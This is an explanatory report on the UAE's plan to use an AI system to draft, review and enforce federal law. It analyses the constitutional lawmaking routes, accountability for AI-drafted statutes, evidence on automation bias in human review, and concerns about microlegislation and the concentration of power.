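# Legitimacy and accountability in the UAE's plan to draft federal law with AI

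## How the UAE makes federal law and where AI would enter

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates, Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ras Al Khaimah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain and Fujairah, each with its own hereditary ruler. Federal law governs immigration, banking, labour relations, crime and many other subjects, and the emirates legislate on the rest. On 14 April 2025 the federal Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office inside its General Secretariat, the staff that supports the Cabinet's work. The office is to build an AI system, which the government calls the Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem, to help draft, review and update the country's law.

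Officials justify the system by the results they expect from it. In *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the Dubai Media Office's announcement of the decision, the Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, promised a "faster and more precise" lawmaking process. Political theorists distinguish output legitimacy, where people accept law because it produces good results, from input legitimacy, where they accept it because those subject to it had a say in making it. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. How much say people in the UAE have, and who can impose consequences on whom, depends first on institutions that date from 1971.

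### The lawmaking bodies

In the English text of Constitute Project's *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)* (1971), the constitution's preamble commits the rulers to move towards "a full-fledged representative democratic regime". For now, the rulers hold most of the power over legislation.

The Federal Supreme Council is the highest federal authority. It consists of the rulers of the seven emirates and meets in private. Each ruler has one vote. A substantive decision needs at least five votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, so either can block a law alone. The other five emirates can block one only if three of them act together. The Council elects the President and Vice President from its members. By convention, the ruler of Abu Dhabi is President. The ruler of Dubai, Sheikh Mohammed, is Vice President and Prime Minister.

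As Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed chairs the Cabinet, which starts all federal legislation. The Cabinet meets in private and decides by majority vote, and the Prime Minister breaks ties.

The Federal National Council (FNC) is the nearest thing the federation has to a parliament. Its 40 members serve four-year terms and may not hold another public office. Abu Dhabi and Dubai have eight seats each, Sharjah and Ras Al Khaimah six each, and the other three emirates four each. The constitution lets each emirate decide how to choose its members. Until 2006 the rulers of the emirates appointed all 40. The rulers now appoint 20, and an electoral college elects the other 20.

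Only citizens whom the authorities select for that college may vote or stand. It had 6,689 members at the first election in 2006, 337,738 in 2019 and 398,879, about a third of citizens, at the most recent election in October 2023. Foreign residents, who are the large majority of the population, cannot vote. The next election is due in October 2027.

FNC members normally meet in public. They can question ministers and approve, amend or reject the bills that the Cabinet sends them, but they have no constitutional power to introduce a bill. They may also debate other matters of general interest and make recommendations, unless the Cabinet notifies them that a debate would harm the country's high interests.

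### Two routes to a binding statute

An ordinary federal law follows Article 110 of the constitution:

1. The Cabinet prepares a bill and sends it to the FNC.
2. The FNC debates the bill and approves, amends or rejects it.
3. The Cabinet submits the bill to the President, who forwards it to the Supreme Council.
4. If the Supreme Council ratifies the bill, the President signs and promulgates it.
5. The government publishes the law in the Official Gazette within two weeks. It takes effect a month after publication, unless the law itself sets another date.

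If the FNC rejects a bill, or adds an amendment that the President or the Supreme Council will not accept, either of them may return the bill to the FNC. The President may also promulgate the bill over the FNC's objection once the Supreme Council has ratified it. One can read Article 110 as allowing this only after the bill has been returned and the FNC has refused it again. The UAE Government's summary of the article presents returning the bill and promulgating it as alternatives, which would let the President skip the second round. On either reading, a rejection by the FNC can at most delay the bill.

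Article 110 also lets the Cabinet bypass the FNC, whose regular session lasts at least seven months a year. If a law is needed when the FNC is not in session, the Cabinet can take the bill directly to the Supreme Council and the President, and need only notify the FNC at its next meeting.

The second route, the federal decree-law, reverses the order of the steps. Under Article 113, the President and the Cabinet may issue a decree-law when the Supreme Council is in recess and legislation is urgently needed, provided that the measure does not conflict with the constitution. They must submit it to the Supreme Council within a week. If the Supreme Council approves it, the decree-law has the same force as any other federal law, and the FNC is notified at its next meeting. Article 113 does not define urgency, and the government has used decree-laws for subjects that do not look like emergencies,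 such as the regulation of charities and other public benefit bodies.

(Articles 114 and 115 deal with ordinary decrees, which the executive uses for matters such as senior appointments. These are a different instrument from decree-laws, despite the similar name.)

### The same amendment on both routes

Suppose the Cabinet wants to amend the federal labour law so that an employer can dismiss a worker with 14 days' notice instead of 30. This hypothetical example uses the real voting rules.

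On the ordinary route, the Cabinet approves the text in a closed meeting and sends it to the FNC. People outside the government can't count on seeing it until the FNC debates it. A valid meeting needs 21 of the 40 members. Passing or rejecting the amendment takes 11 votes if exactly 21 members attend and 21 votes if all 40 do. If the 20 elected members all voted against the 20 appointed ones, the chair of the session would break the tie.

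Even if the FNC votes 40 to none against shortening the notice period, and unanimously rejects the amendment again when the President sends it back, the President can sign it into law with the support of five rulers, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The amendment fails if the ruler of Dubai votes against it, even if the other six rulers vote in favour.

On the decree-law route, the President and the Cabinet issue the 14-day rule while the Supreme Council is in recess and submit it to the Council within a week. Approval again requires five of the seven rulers, and no FNC member votes at any point. The five must include the two rulers who serve as President and Prime Minister. Both have already taken part in issuing the rule, so the outcome depends on three more votes.

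If the Supreme Council disapproves, the decree-law loses its force. The constitution's wording implies that the decree-law can bind people until then, and the Council may decide to let the earlier effects stand. A worker dismissed on the third day with 14 days' notice might therefore have no remedy, even though the rule lost its force within the month.

In both versions, the Federal Supreme Court can find an enacted law unconstitutional if an emirate challenges it or another court refers the question.

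### What the planned system would do

The Cabinet described the system in April 2025 as a new way of developing legislation, and officials have since added details. The system would start from a database that, according to Dubai Media Office, would link federal and local legislation to court rulings, government procedures and public services.

By January 2026 the plan had grown into what officials call a "unified regulatory digital twin", a copy of the country's law that changes as the law does. The term comes from a white paper that the General Secretariat wrote with the consultancy PwC and Presight, a company in the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. UAE Legislation, the government's legislation portal, summarises the paper in *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). The white paper describes the twin as "a live digital replica of all lawmaking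 materials and their operation", as quoted in the law firm Pinsent Masons' report *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*. The twin would also cover the rules of the Dubai and Abu Dhabi financial free zones, which have their own commercial law.

Maryam Al Hammadi, the Secretary-General of the Cabinet, gave the fullest account of the drafting function in a speech in Dubai in November 2026. According to *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a report in the Arabic-language Dubai newspaper Al Bayan, the system would use agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. It would follow developments abroad as they happen, find gaps in UAE legislation and propose drafts for specialists to review. A statute that began this way would count here as an AI-drafted law, because an AI system first produced its text or a substantial part of it, no matter who edited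 and approved it later.

Al Hammadi also listed the public's views among the things the system would connect to legislation, which the April 2025 announcement did not. Including them could affect input legitimacy, but much depends on whose views the system would collect and whether anyone would have to act on them. The reported speech did not make either point clear.

Other functions concern a law's effects. UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) describes a May 2025 briefing for more than 120 federal and local officials. The General Secretariat said there that the system would simulate a regulation's impact before it was issued and measure the real impact afterwards. It also spoke of enforcing rules immediately through direct links to government databases. That goes well beyond drafting, since the system that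 suggested a rule could then help to apply it.

The General Secretariat justified the plan by pointing to the growing number of regulations, which sometimes duplicate or overlap one another and are hard to keep up to date. A searchable map of the whole body of law is a sensible way to address that problem, and it would be useful even if AI were never used to draft laws.

Speed has been the more prominent promise. The April announcement forecast a legislative process up to 70 percent faster, and the May briefing described cutting it "from months to weeks". The government has not said how long the process takes on average now, so outsiders could not check whether the system had met the target. Pinsent Masons reports, however, that one of the white paper's principles puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law".

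### Where AI would act on each route

The table sets the announced functions against the constitutional steps. Officials have said throughout that people will approve and issue every law.

| Step | Ordinary bill | Decree-law | Announced role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a need for change | Before the formal procedure | Before the formal procedure | Planned: detect gaps and conflicts, suggest amendments |
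| Writing the text | Cabinet prepares a bill | President and Cabinet prepare a decree-law | Planned: propose a draft for specialists to review, simulate its effects |
| Cabinet decision | Private meeting, majority vote | Private meeting, majority vote; President and Cabinet then issue the measure | Launched September 2026: analysis and recommendations for ministers |
| FNC | Debate and vote, open to override | Notification after approval | None |
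| Supreme Council | Five of seven rulers, before promulgation | Five of seven rulers, after promulgation | None |
| Life of the law | In force | In force unless the Supreme Council disapproves | Planned: measure effects, monitor compliance, suggest updates |

All the announced roles come either before the FNC receives a text or after the text has become law. In the labour example, the system might identify frequent court disputes about notice periods, compare the federal rule with those of the free zones, propose 14 days and forecast the effect on hiring. Specialists would check the draft and ministers would vote on it before 21 or more FNC members began to discuss it. The problem, wording and supporting forecast would all have originated with an AI system. If the government chose a decree-law, nobody outside the executive and the emirates' rulers would need to examine the proposal before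 it took effect.

The same pattern limits where the promised time savings can come from. The constitution's fixed periods are short: a week to submit a decree-law, two weeks to publish a law, and a month before it takes effect, unless the law sets a different period. Most of the time saved in going from months to weeks would have to come from preparation, where AI could plausibly save a lot of work, or from the FNC's deliberation, for which the constitution sets no minimum length. Dubai Media Office said AI tools would shorten enactment as well as research, drafting and evaluation, but it did not explain how they would shorten a stage that consists of debates and votes.

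### What is running and what is planned

On 2 September 2026 the Cabinet approved the launch and use of an AI adviser. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) describes it as 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies, legislation and strategies. According to Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد يوجه 3 رسائل رئيسية لفرق العمل* (2026), they assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of items on the Cabinet's agenda, compare the items with practice abroad and make recommendations. Bills and decree-laws both pass through the Cabinet, so the adviser can now affect either. Neither report mentions drafting bills as one of the adviser's tasks or links the adviser to the Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem.

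At the same meeting, the Cabinet adopted an AI-supported procedure for issuing its own decisions, in which the adviser also plays a part. Cabinet decisions rank below federal laws, and the constitution forbids the Cabinet from amending a law through its implementing regulations. But these decisions can still matter a good deal to the people they bind. In the November speech, for example, Al Hammadi mentioned that one on self-driving vehicles was being prepared. The Cabinet can issue such rules without a vote in the FNC or the Supreme Council, so AI may shape them before it shapes statutes.

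The larger system is not yet in service. Nineteen months after the Cabinet approved its launch, Al Hammadi described it as under development, with the 70 percent gain in speed still a target. Al Bayan reported that the government hopes to open it in 2027 to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists. It is unclear whether "legislators" includes members of the FNC or only the officials who prepare legislation. The project is part of a wider programme that aims to move half of government work to agentic AI within two years.

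As of early December 2026, the government had not publicly identified any enacted federal law as AI-drafted, but officials could already be using general AI tools to prepare bills without disclosing it.

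## Who answers for the text, and whether AI only assists

If an AI-drafted federal law contains a harmful provision, the people who approved and signed the law are legally responsible. Ministers are politically responsible if someone can dismiss them over the provision. Practical responsibility lies with whoever chose the AI model, the data it drew on and the instructions it followed. The constitution deals with legal and political responsibility but has no rules on the choice of software.

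### Who approves and signs

The Cabinet prepares a bill, the Supreme Council approves it and the President signs it. None of these steps depends on who or what wrote the text. If the Cabinet adopts a bill that an AI system drafted, it is the Cabinet's bill, just as if a civil servant or an outside law firm had written it. The same is true of a decree-law.

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council, and the boards of federal bodies and government companies from January 2026. Under the constitution, the Cabinet consists of the Prime Minister, his deputies and the ministers. Ministers must be citizens and must swear an oath before the President. An AI system can therefore advise the Cabinet but cannot vote in it. It is unclear whether the AI adviser that the Cabinet launched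 in September 2026 fills this advisory seat or is a separate system.

### Who can dismiss them

In the Constitute Project's English text, Article 64 makes the Prime Minister, his deputies and the ministers collectively "politically answerable" to the President and the Supreme Council for carrying out general policy. Each is also personally answerable to them for his or her ministry or office. The President can remove the Prime Minister with the Supreme Council's approval, and the whole Cabinet then falls. The President can remove other ministers on the Prime Minister's proposal.

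These are real sanctions, but the people who can impose them also take part in making the laws. The Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed, sits on the Supreme Council as ruler of Dubai, and a substantive decision there needs Dubai's vote. Removing a Prime Minister is presumably a substantive decision. If so, he could block his own removal unless the Council's internal rules required him to stand aside. Voters cannot remove the rulers who sit on the Council.

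The FNC can demand explanations. Under Article 93, the Prime Minister, a deputy or the competent minister must answer members' questions about matters within their remit. Maryam Al Hammadi is a minister of state as well as Secretary-General of the Cabinet, so a member could presumably ask her which AI model the Regulatory Intelligence Office uses, or how many of its drafts the specialists have rejected. If the Cabinet turns down an FNC recommendation, it must give its reasons.

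That is only half of accountability, because the FNC cannot punish a bad answer. The constitution does not let it hold a vote of no confidence, and the President can dissolve it with the Supreme Council's approval.

Article 99 also allows the Federal Supreme Court to call ministers, and senior officials appointed by decree, to account for their official conduct. It can do so only if the Supreme Council asks.

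### Who chose the model, the data and the instructions

According to the Dubai Media Office, the Regulatory Intelligence Office leads the system's "design, implementation, and coordination". The Office is part of the General Secretariat, so its staff answer to the Prime Minister through Al Hammadi.

Their technical choices can amount to policy choices. In the labour law example, the system would forecast the effects of different notice periods. It might propose 14 days if it had been told to give most weight to hiring, or 45 if it had been told to give most weight to job security. Either draft could come with a competent justification, and a minister who read only the draft might not realise that anyone had made the choice. Pinsent Masons reports that the white paper also plans to monitor enacted laws against "defined metrics". This raises the same issue, because whoever defines the metrics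 helps to decide which laws look like failures.

Two companies, Presight and PwC, are helping to develop the system. Presight's release (2026) describes the regulatory model as the product of a partnership between the company and the government. In the same release, Hani Ashkar, a PwC partner, calls PwC "the strategic partner" and says it is contributing to the system's design. PwC Middle East's white paper *Designing AI-Enabled Regulation for the Governments of the Future* names PwC Legal Middle East as a co-author. PwC therefore helped to write the safeguards for a system it is also helping to design. Governments often hire consultants for both kinds of work, but this overlap means the white paper cannot count as an outside assessment.

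Neither company's announcement identifies the AI model or explains who will write its instructions. The companies answer to the government under their contracts. They would not answer to the FNC, which questions ministers, or fall under the Supreme Court's power over ministers and senior officials. If a software update changed how the system drafted penalties, the minister would still be answerable for the resulting law, but might depend on a contractor to find out what had gone wrong. A contract that guaranteed access to records and let government engineers inspect the system would reduce that dependence, but the announcements do not describe the contracts' terms.

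The Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which Sheikh Mohammed announced in June 2026, might supervise some of this. It combines AI oversight, digital government and data regulation. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) describes it as headed by a minister of state and reporting directly to the Cabinet. But if its remit extends to the lawmaking system, it would be checking a project of the Cabinet it reports to.

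### Who can challenge a law in court

Under Article 99, the Federal Supreme Court can review a federal law only if an emirate challenges it or a court hearing a relevant case refers it. Individuals, companies and the FNC cannot challenge a law there directly.

Under Article 101 the Court's judgment is final and binds everyone. If the Court finds that a federal law conflicts with the constitution, the authority concerned must immediately remove or correct the violation. The lawmaking bodies therefore decide the wording of the replacement, and they could use the AI system again to draft it.

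The Court tests whether a law conflicts with the constitution. A statute that rests on a mistaken forecast, or contains a clause that no official properly read, may still be constitutional. The constitution has no rule against machine drafting, so the Court would have no reason to reject a law just because AI drafted it.

### The government's case

Officials have been consistent about the limits of the system. At the May 2025 briefing, according to UAE Legislation, the General Secretariat called AI "a supporting tool, not a substitute for human diligence" and said that human legislators would approve and issue regulations. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Al Hammadi likewise said that AI could inform decisions but that responsibility and authority must stay "firmly human", according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026).

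The white paper turns this into a framework called Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop. According to UAE Legislation's summary, AI assists legislators without replacing them, and humans remain the decision-makers "at every critical point from data to decision". A separate procedure, the Regulatory Intelligence Innovation Loop, governs how officials propose, evaluate, pilot and deploy new uses of AI within the system.

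A good argument supports these promises. In most countries, officials whom the public cannot name draft ministers' bills, and governments often pay law firms to review legislation. People still hold the minister responsible, because the minister could have refused the text. If that is acceptable when a junior lawyer writes the first draft, it is not obvious why it should be unacceptable when software does.

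AI could also improve review. According to Pinsent Masons' description of the white paper, the system should find "gaps, conflicts and redundancies" that conventional methods easily miss. In *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight*, Hashem Al Ahdal (2025), a lawyer at the firm BSA, writes that the system could make lawmaking easier to audit by keeping every version of a draft and a record of each decision. A well-kept log would show when a clause changed and who accepted the change, even if the drafter could not remember the reason six months later.

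The published accounts are much less specific about how officials would exercise control. The official summary does not identify the critical points, name the official who decides at each one or explain who can halt the system. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks the white paper's commitment "suggests" role-based authorities, audit trails and kill switches, which stop a system at once. Her inference about what the government envisages does not establish that these controls exist.

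The framework's legal force is also uncertain, because a white paper is a policy document and officials can depart from it without breaking the law. Al Ahdal, who supports the project, recommends writing into law the rules that AI only assists and that human review is compulsory at each stage. Nidal Al Tunaiji, a columnist in Al Bayan, also welcomes AI tools for analysing legislation but insists on human oversight, transparency and respect for constitutional powers.

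### Assistant or co-legislator

Rony Medaglia, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, told the Financial Times that he saw in the plan an "underlying ambition to basically turn AI into some sort of co-legislator" (*UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first*, 2025). In the same article, Vincent Straub, a researcher at Oxford, distinguished a tool that categorises and drafts from one that can "predict and anticipate" which legal changes a country will need.

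Straub's distinction shows what is unusual about the plan. A junior lawyer usually drafts a law to carry out what a minister has already decided. The planned system would look for problems across the whole body of law, propose a solution, write it and forecast its effects. Each of those steps narrows what the human reviewers consider. For example, they can reject a proposed 14-day notice period, but they may never ask why the system raised notice periods instead of workplace injuries. But a human policy unit can also narrow what ministers consider, and ministers can always raise a subject themselves.

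The *Financial Times* article also raised doubts about reliability. Straub warned that AI models "continue to hallucinate", meaning they state false things as fact. Marina De Vos, a computer scientist at Bath, worried that AI might propose things that make sense to a machine but not in a human society. Both spoke in April 2025, and models have become far more capable since. Better models will make fewer obvious mistakes, but reviewers who rarely find an error may stop looking hard for one.

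No announced plan gives AI a vote or a signature, so the system is only an assistant in terms of legal authority. Whether it also only assists in shaping the law depends on how well people review its output.

### How well people check machine-written advice

Experiments suggest that expertise and training are not enough to make people reliable reviewers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Half received sound advice throughout, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

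The doctors who received sound advice averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but those given flawed advice evidently missed many of the errors. The study doesn't show that they would have done better without AI, because the comparison group also had its help. Part of the gap may reflect how much the correct advice helped.

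*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content tended to show gains. Combinations also did well when the people were better than the AI at the task, and badly when the AI was better.

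Lawmaking involves both kinds of task. Writing a clause is creating content, where the results favour the government's plan. Deciding whether to accept a finished clause is closer to the tasks in which people added little or did harm. Neither study involved legislation, and a team of legal specialists with several weeks would probably catch more than a doctor working alone under time pressure. But the doctors' cases had correct answers, an advantage that legislative reviewers often lack. A reviewer can check whether a draft cites the right article of the labour law, but has no correct answer against which to check the length of a notice period.

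### What a 70 percent cut would require

The time available for review also matters, and the government's target of a 70 percent cut could shorten it. Suppose a law takes 100 days from first proposal to enactment, with 40 for drafting and 60 for review and agreement. These figures are invented, since the government has published no breakdown. Even if AI reduced drafting to zero, the process would still take 60 days. The target allows only 30, so review and agreement would have to take half as long as before.

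The result depends on how much of the process is drafting and how much of the drafting AI can eliminate:

| Drafting, out of 100 days | Drafting time AI removes | Time left for review and agreement within 30 days | Cut needed in review and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | All | 30 of 60 days | 50% |
| 40 days | Half | 10 of 60 days | 83% |
| 60 days | All | 30 of 40 days | 25% |
| 60 days | Half | 0 of 40 days | 100% |
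| 70 days | All | 30 of 30 days | None |

Only if drafting took at least 70 of the 100 days could the government reach the target without touching anything else.

The government could reply that its target is "up to" 70 percent, so it may apply only to the simplest laws. The target also covers research and evaluation, which AI could shorten without anyone thinking less carefully. If 20 of the 60 days in the original example were spent searching for conflicting provisions and comparing foreign laws, and AI did all of that instantly as well, 40 days of human judgement and negotiation would remain. Officials would then need to save only 10 more. Some of those might be days when a file sat waiting, and cutting them would not reduce scrutiny.

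Another reply is that the white paper ranks coherence and clarity above "faster law", which implies that officials should accept a slower process when speed would damage the text. But the 70 percent target was still in place in November 2026, and officials have not announced a comparable numerical target for the quality of review.

Shorter cycles could also increase the number of texts that people have to read. If the government kept the same number of bills in preparation at any one time but finished each in 30 days instead of 100, it would complete more than three times as many a year. It might choose not to, but the system is supposed to keep suggesting updates, and Pinsent Masons expects businesses to face more frequent rule changes. Even without the new system, an earlier programme updated 90 percent of federal legislation, according to the UAE Cabinet. Unless the number of specialists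 grew with the number of drafts, each draft would get less of their attention.

### A trade licence and a statute

In her November 2026 speech, Al Bayan reports, Al Hammadi discussed administrative decisions made by AI. She gave the example of an AI agent that processes a trade licence application and issues the licence. She said that a faster procedure must come with fair treatment, and that the applicant must be able to find out which body is responsible and object to a wrong or biased decision.

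That is a sensible standard, but a worker bound by the hypothetical 14-day rule would have much less. The worker could find out that the Cabinet prepared the law and the President signed it, but has no evident right to learn whether AI proposed the 14 days or what it was told to aim for. To contest the rule, the worker would first need a case, for instance against the employer. The judge would then have to refer the question to the Federal Supreme Court, which would consider only whether the rule was constitutional. Article 41 gives everyone a right to complain to the authorities, including the courts, but only about violations of the rights in that part of the constitution. A complaint that the notice period was merely unwise would probably not qualify.

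People can object earlier. The UAE Government's *Where to find UAE federal laws* describes an official platform where the public can take part in reviewing draft federal laws, subject to set rules. A comment at that stage can influence a law, but it is not an appeal.

Some of this difference is normal. A licence decision concerns one applicant, while a statute applies to everyone, and few countries let people appeal against a law because they dislike it. Where people elect their lawmakers, they can vote them out instead. In the UAE, citizens who have a vote can replace half of the FNC but cannot remove a minister, and foreign workers have no vote. Most people bound by a federal law have nothing comparable, at any stage, to the licence applicant's right to object.

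The two cases could also merge, because the General Secretariat wants the system to enforce rules immediately through government databases. A company might then receive an automatic penalty under a rule that the same system had drafted. Al Hammadi's standard would let the company argue that the system had applied the rule wrongly, but not that the rule itself was bad.

### How to recognise real review

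A signature on the final text does not show how carefully the reviewer read it. Al Ahdal recommends a robust approval record, periodic audits of models and data with independent oversight, and compulsory human review before a draft is submitted for approval. A useful approval record would identify the reviewer, the version they read, the changes made and the reasons for accepting the rest. It would also include the instructions given to the system.

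The share of drafts that specialists reject or substantially rewrite is useful to know but ambiguous, because a rate near zero could mean that the drafts are excellent or that nobody is reading them closely. A better test is to plant errors in some drafts, such as a wrong cross-reference or a penalty ten times too high, and count how many the reviewers find. The doctors' study used a similar method. The General Secretariat could run such a test before it opens the system in 2027, without publishing any confidential bill.

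The order of work also matters. Specialists who write down the problem and the main options before they see the system's proposal can compare it with their own analysis, while those who start from a finished draft will tend to focus on its wording. The hours they spend on each draft also help show whether review is being cut. The whole process could take less time because files move faster between offices, even if people spend just as long reading and arguing over each draft. If those hours also fell, the time saved would be coming out of the review.

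Reviewers also need the power to reject a draft. That requires a named official who can do so, whose promotion does not depend on meeting the 70 percent target, and who has at some point stopped a draft that ministers wanted.

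## Whether AI drafting concentrates power and what the public can see

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, worry less about errors in AI-drafted laws than about powerful people using AI lawmaking to advance their own interests. In Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, they accept that AI may make up facts or misjudge what people consider fair. But human drafters also make mistakes, such as the typo in a 900-page law that nearly brought down the US health care reforms in 2015. Having specialists catch every error would not address the concern about such misuse, because the specialists would still be working for whoever ordered the draft.

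### Rules for every special case

Schneier and Sanders respond to the promise of faster lawmaking by pointing out that drafting is rarely the bottleneck. Amending the text, trading concessions and reaching agreement take much longer, "even when that politicking is happening among a small group of monarchic elites".

They expect AI to affect the detail of laws more than the speed of lawmaking. Because research and drafting take little effort with AI, a government could write separate provisions for dozens or even thousands of special cases, and whoever directed the system could get exactly what they wanted in each. Some of these provisions might be microlegislation, the political scientist Amy McKay's term for small provisions that serve a narrow interest and are hard for readers to notice.

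Suppose the labour law amendment set 840 notice periods, one for each combination of seven emirates, ten industries, four firm sizes and three contract types. Human drafters would be unlikely to attempt this, but an AI system could write all the rules quickly and justify each one. One rule might let very large construction firms in a single emirate dismiss fixed-term workers with three days' notice. If only one company fitted that description, a reader would need to know the industry well to see who benefited from the rule.

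The constitution gives people who want such exemptions a reason to seek them in a statute. Article 60 bars the Cabinet from using implementing regulations to exempt particular people from a law, and Article 133 allows tax exemptions only in cases that a law specifies.

Microlegislation would work differently in the UAE than in a country where parliament can reject a bill. The rulers can override the FNC, so they have little need to hide a clause from it. Officials, contractors and companies with influence over a draft have more to gain from hiding a clause, because they need to get it past the ministers and rulers. Microlegislation could therefore weaken the rulers' control over the law as well as extend it.

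### Powers the rulers already have

One objection to Schneier and Sanders is that AI would give the rulers no new authority. The government's recent record supports this. If it numbers its measures consecutively, it made at least 33 decree-laws and eight ordinary federal laws in 2025. Cleary Gottlieb's *UAE Capital Markets Overhaul 2026* (2026) describes Decree-Law No. 33, and InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, lists Federal Law No. 8.

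| 2025 | Ordinary federal laws | Decree-laws |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number | 8 | 33 |
| FNC's role | Debate and vote | Notification after approval |
| Examples of subjects | Veterinary quarantine, agricultural quarantine, trade in endangered species, new plant varieties | Civil code, family law, corporate tax, companies, central bank, capital markets, narcotics |

The preambles show this difference. UAE Legislation's *Federal Law No. (6) of 2025 Regarding Veterinary Quarantine* (2025) records approval by the Cabinet and the FNC and ratification by the Supreme Council. The preamble to UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Regarding the Regulation of Capital Market* (2025) mentions the Cabinet's approval but not the FNC's.

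The government did not need a vote in the FNC to issue Decree-Law No. 25, which replaced the whole of the 1985 civil code, as Squire Patton Boggs' *Client update on the new civil law in the UAE* explains. The decree-law also lowered the age of majority from 21 lunar years, a little over 20 solar years, to 18. According to Gulf Today's *UAE's new law reducing legal age of maturity from 21 to 18* (2026), people of 18 can now sign employment and rental contracts and bring lawsuits on their own behalf.

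Article 113 requires these measures to be urgent, and it is hard to see why some of them were. UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Regarding the Capital Market Authority* (2025) gives an issue date of 1 October 2025 and an effective date of 1 January 2026. The FNC's regular session begins in the third week of October, so members would have had about ten weeks to debate the measure before it took effect. The government may have wanted to give the markets time to prepare, but it could have done that by publishing a bill.

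The figures for 2026 are incomplete, and the number of decree-laws issued that year is unclear. Federal Law No. 1 of 2026 is the annual budget, and its preamble records the FNC's approval (UAE Ministry of Finance, *قانون اتحادي رقم 1 لسنة 2026 في شأن ربط الميزانية العامة للاتحاد*, 2026). The constitution requires the government to send the draft budget to the FNC.

The claim that the government updated 90 percent of federal legislation also concerns work done before the new system. Al Hammadi made the claim at Davos in January 2026, when the system was still in development, according to the UAE Cabinet. In its account, the Cabinet does not define an update or explain which measures make up the total, so a new civil code and a change to one article might each count as one update. The figure suggests that the government can revise law on a large scale, but it does not measure how much the law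 changed or improved.

This record also weakens one of Schneier and Sanders's points. When fewer people have to agree on a law, drafting is more likely to be the bottleneck. A decree-law skips the FNC, so skilled drafters' time may be one of the main limits on the government's ability to issue a long technical measure such as a civil code. If so, AI could increase the rulers' practical power without changing their authority.

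*The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret, 2025) compared the UAE with Kuwait using 62 public documents and 39 interviews with officials. It found that concentrated authority and credible sanctions helped the UAE turn pilot projects into hundreds of working services. In Kuwait, which has similar financial resources, more bodies could block a project, and AI projects stayed at the pilot stage. The study covered public services, not legislation, but having fewer bodies that can block a project could also help an AI lawmaking system spread quickly in the UAE.

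### Drafting, measuring and enforcing in one system

The cost of enforcement normally limits how detailed a law can usefully be. Inspectors could not reliably apply 840 notice periods, but software with access to employment records could apply them all to every dismissal from the day the law took effect.

The direct links to government databases that UAE Legislation describes would make this possible, and Al Bayan reports that the system would assess a law's effects in real time. If dismissals rose under the 14-day rule, the system might detect the increase within days and propose another change. A journalist or researcher could take months to examine the first version, which might no longer be in force by then.

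Abu Dhabi already has a working example on a smaller scale. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) describes software that turns selected regulations into automated checks, with a first pilot covering food imports. Officials can also use the system to find conflicts between rules and test proposed changes before introducing them. Officials remain responsible for final decisions, and the government does not intend the software to make autonomous decisions in high-stakes areas or in cases that materially affect individual rights.

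Automation could also reduce some kinds of arbitrary power. An inspector who cannot override the software cannot easily waive a rule for a friend. The Abu Dhabi software links each decision to the clause behind it, so an importer has something specific to dispute. But automation moves discretion from the inspector to whoever writes the rule, and the software would apply a biased rule as consistently as a fair one.

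An outside body that measured the effects of laws would make it harder for the General Secretariat to hide its failures. The constitution provides for an independent Auditor-General, but the role is to audit accounts. The Auditor-General could examine what the Regulatory Intelligence Office spends, but the role doesn't clearly include checking whether the system's forecasts were accurate.

Data protection is another weak point. The General Secretariat promised that the system would comply with UAE data protection law. But according to Morgan Lewis, as of June 2026 the government had still not issued the regulations needed to implement important parts of the main federal data protection law, including people's rights over their data.

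Toukan (2025), in *The Gulf's AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, argues that AI without adequate guardrails could strengthen Gulf governments' ability to suppress dissent. She thinks AI could make these countries more or less authoritarian, depending partly on regulation, but warns that much of their current AI policy is not binding. Her article is about AI in general, but a lawmaking system with access to government databases would raise the same concern if officials used it to find and penalise critics. They have announced no such use.

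### What one legal map could do to the emirates

The system's database would cover local as well as federal law, so it could also affect the balance of power between the federation and the emirates. The constitution reserves some subjects, such as immigration and education, to the federation. Article 149 lets the emirates legislate too on others, including labour relations, company law and environmental protection, as long as they respect the priority of federal law.

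If local and federal law conflict, Article 151 voids the local provision only as far as necessary to remove the conflict. The Federal Supreme Court settles any dispute. Conflicts may now go unnoticed until they matter to someone. A single map of both sets of laws would let the Cabinet's staff look for them systematically.

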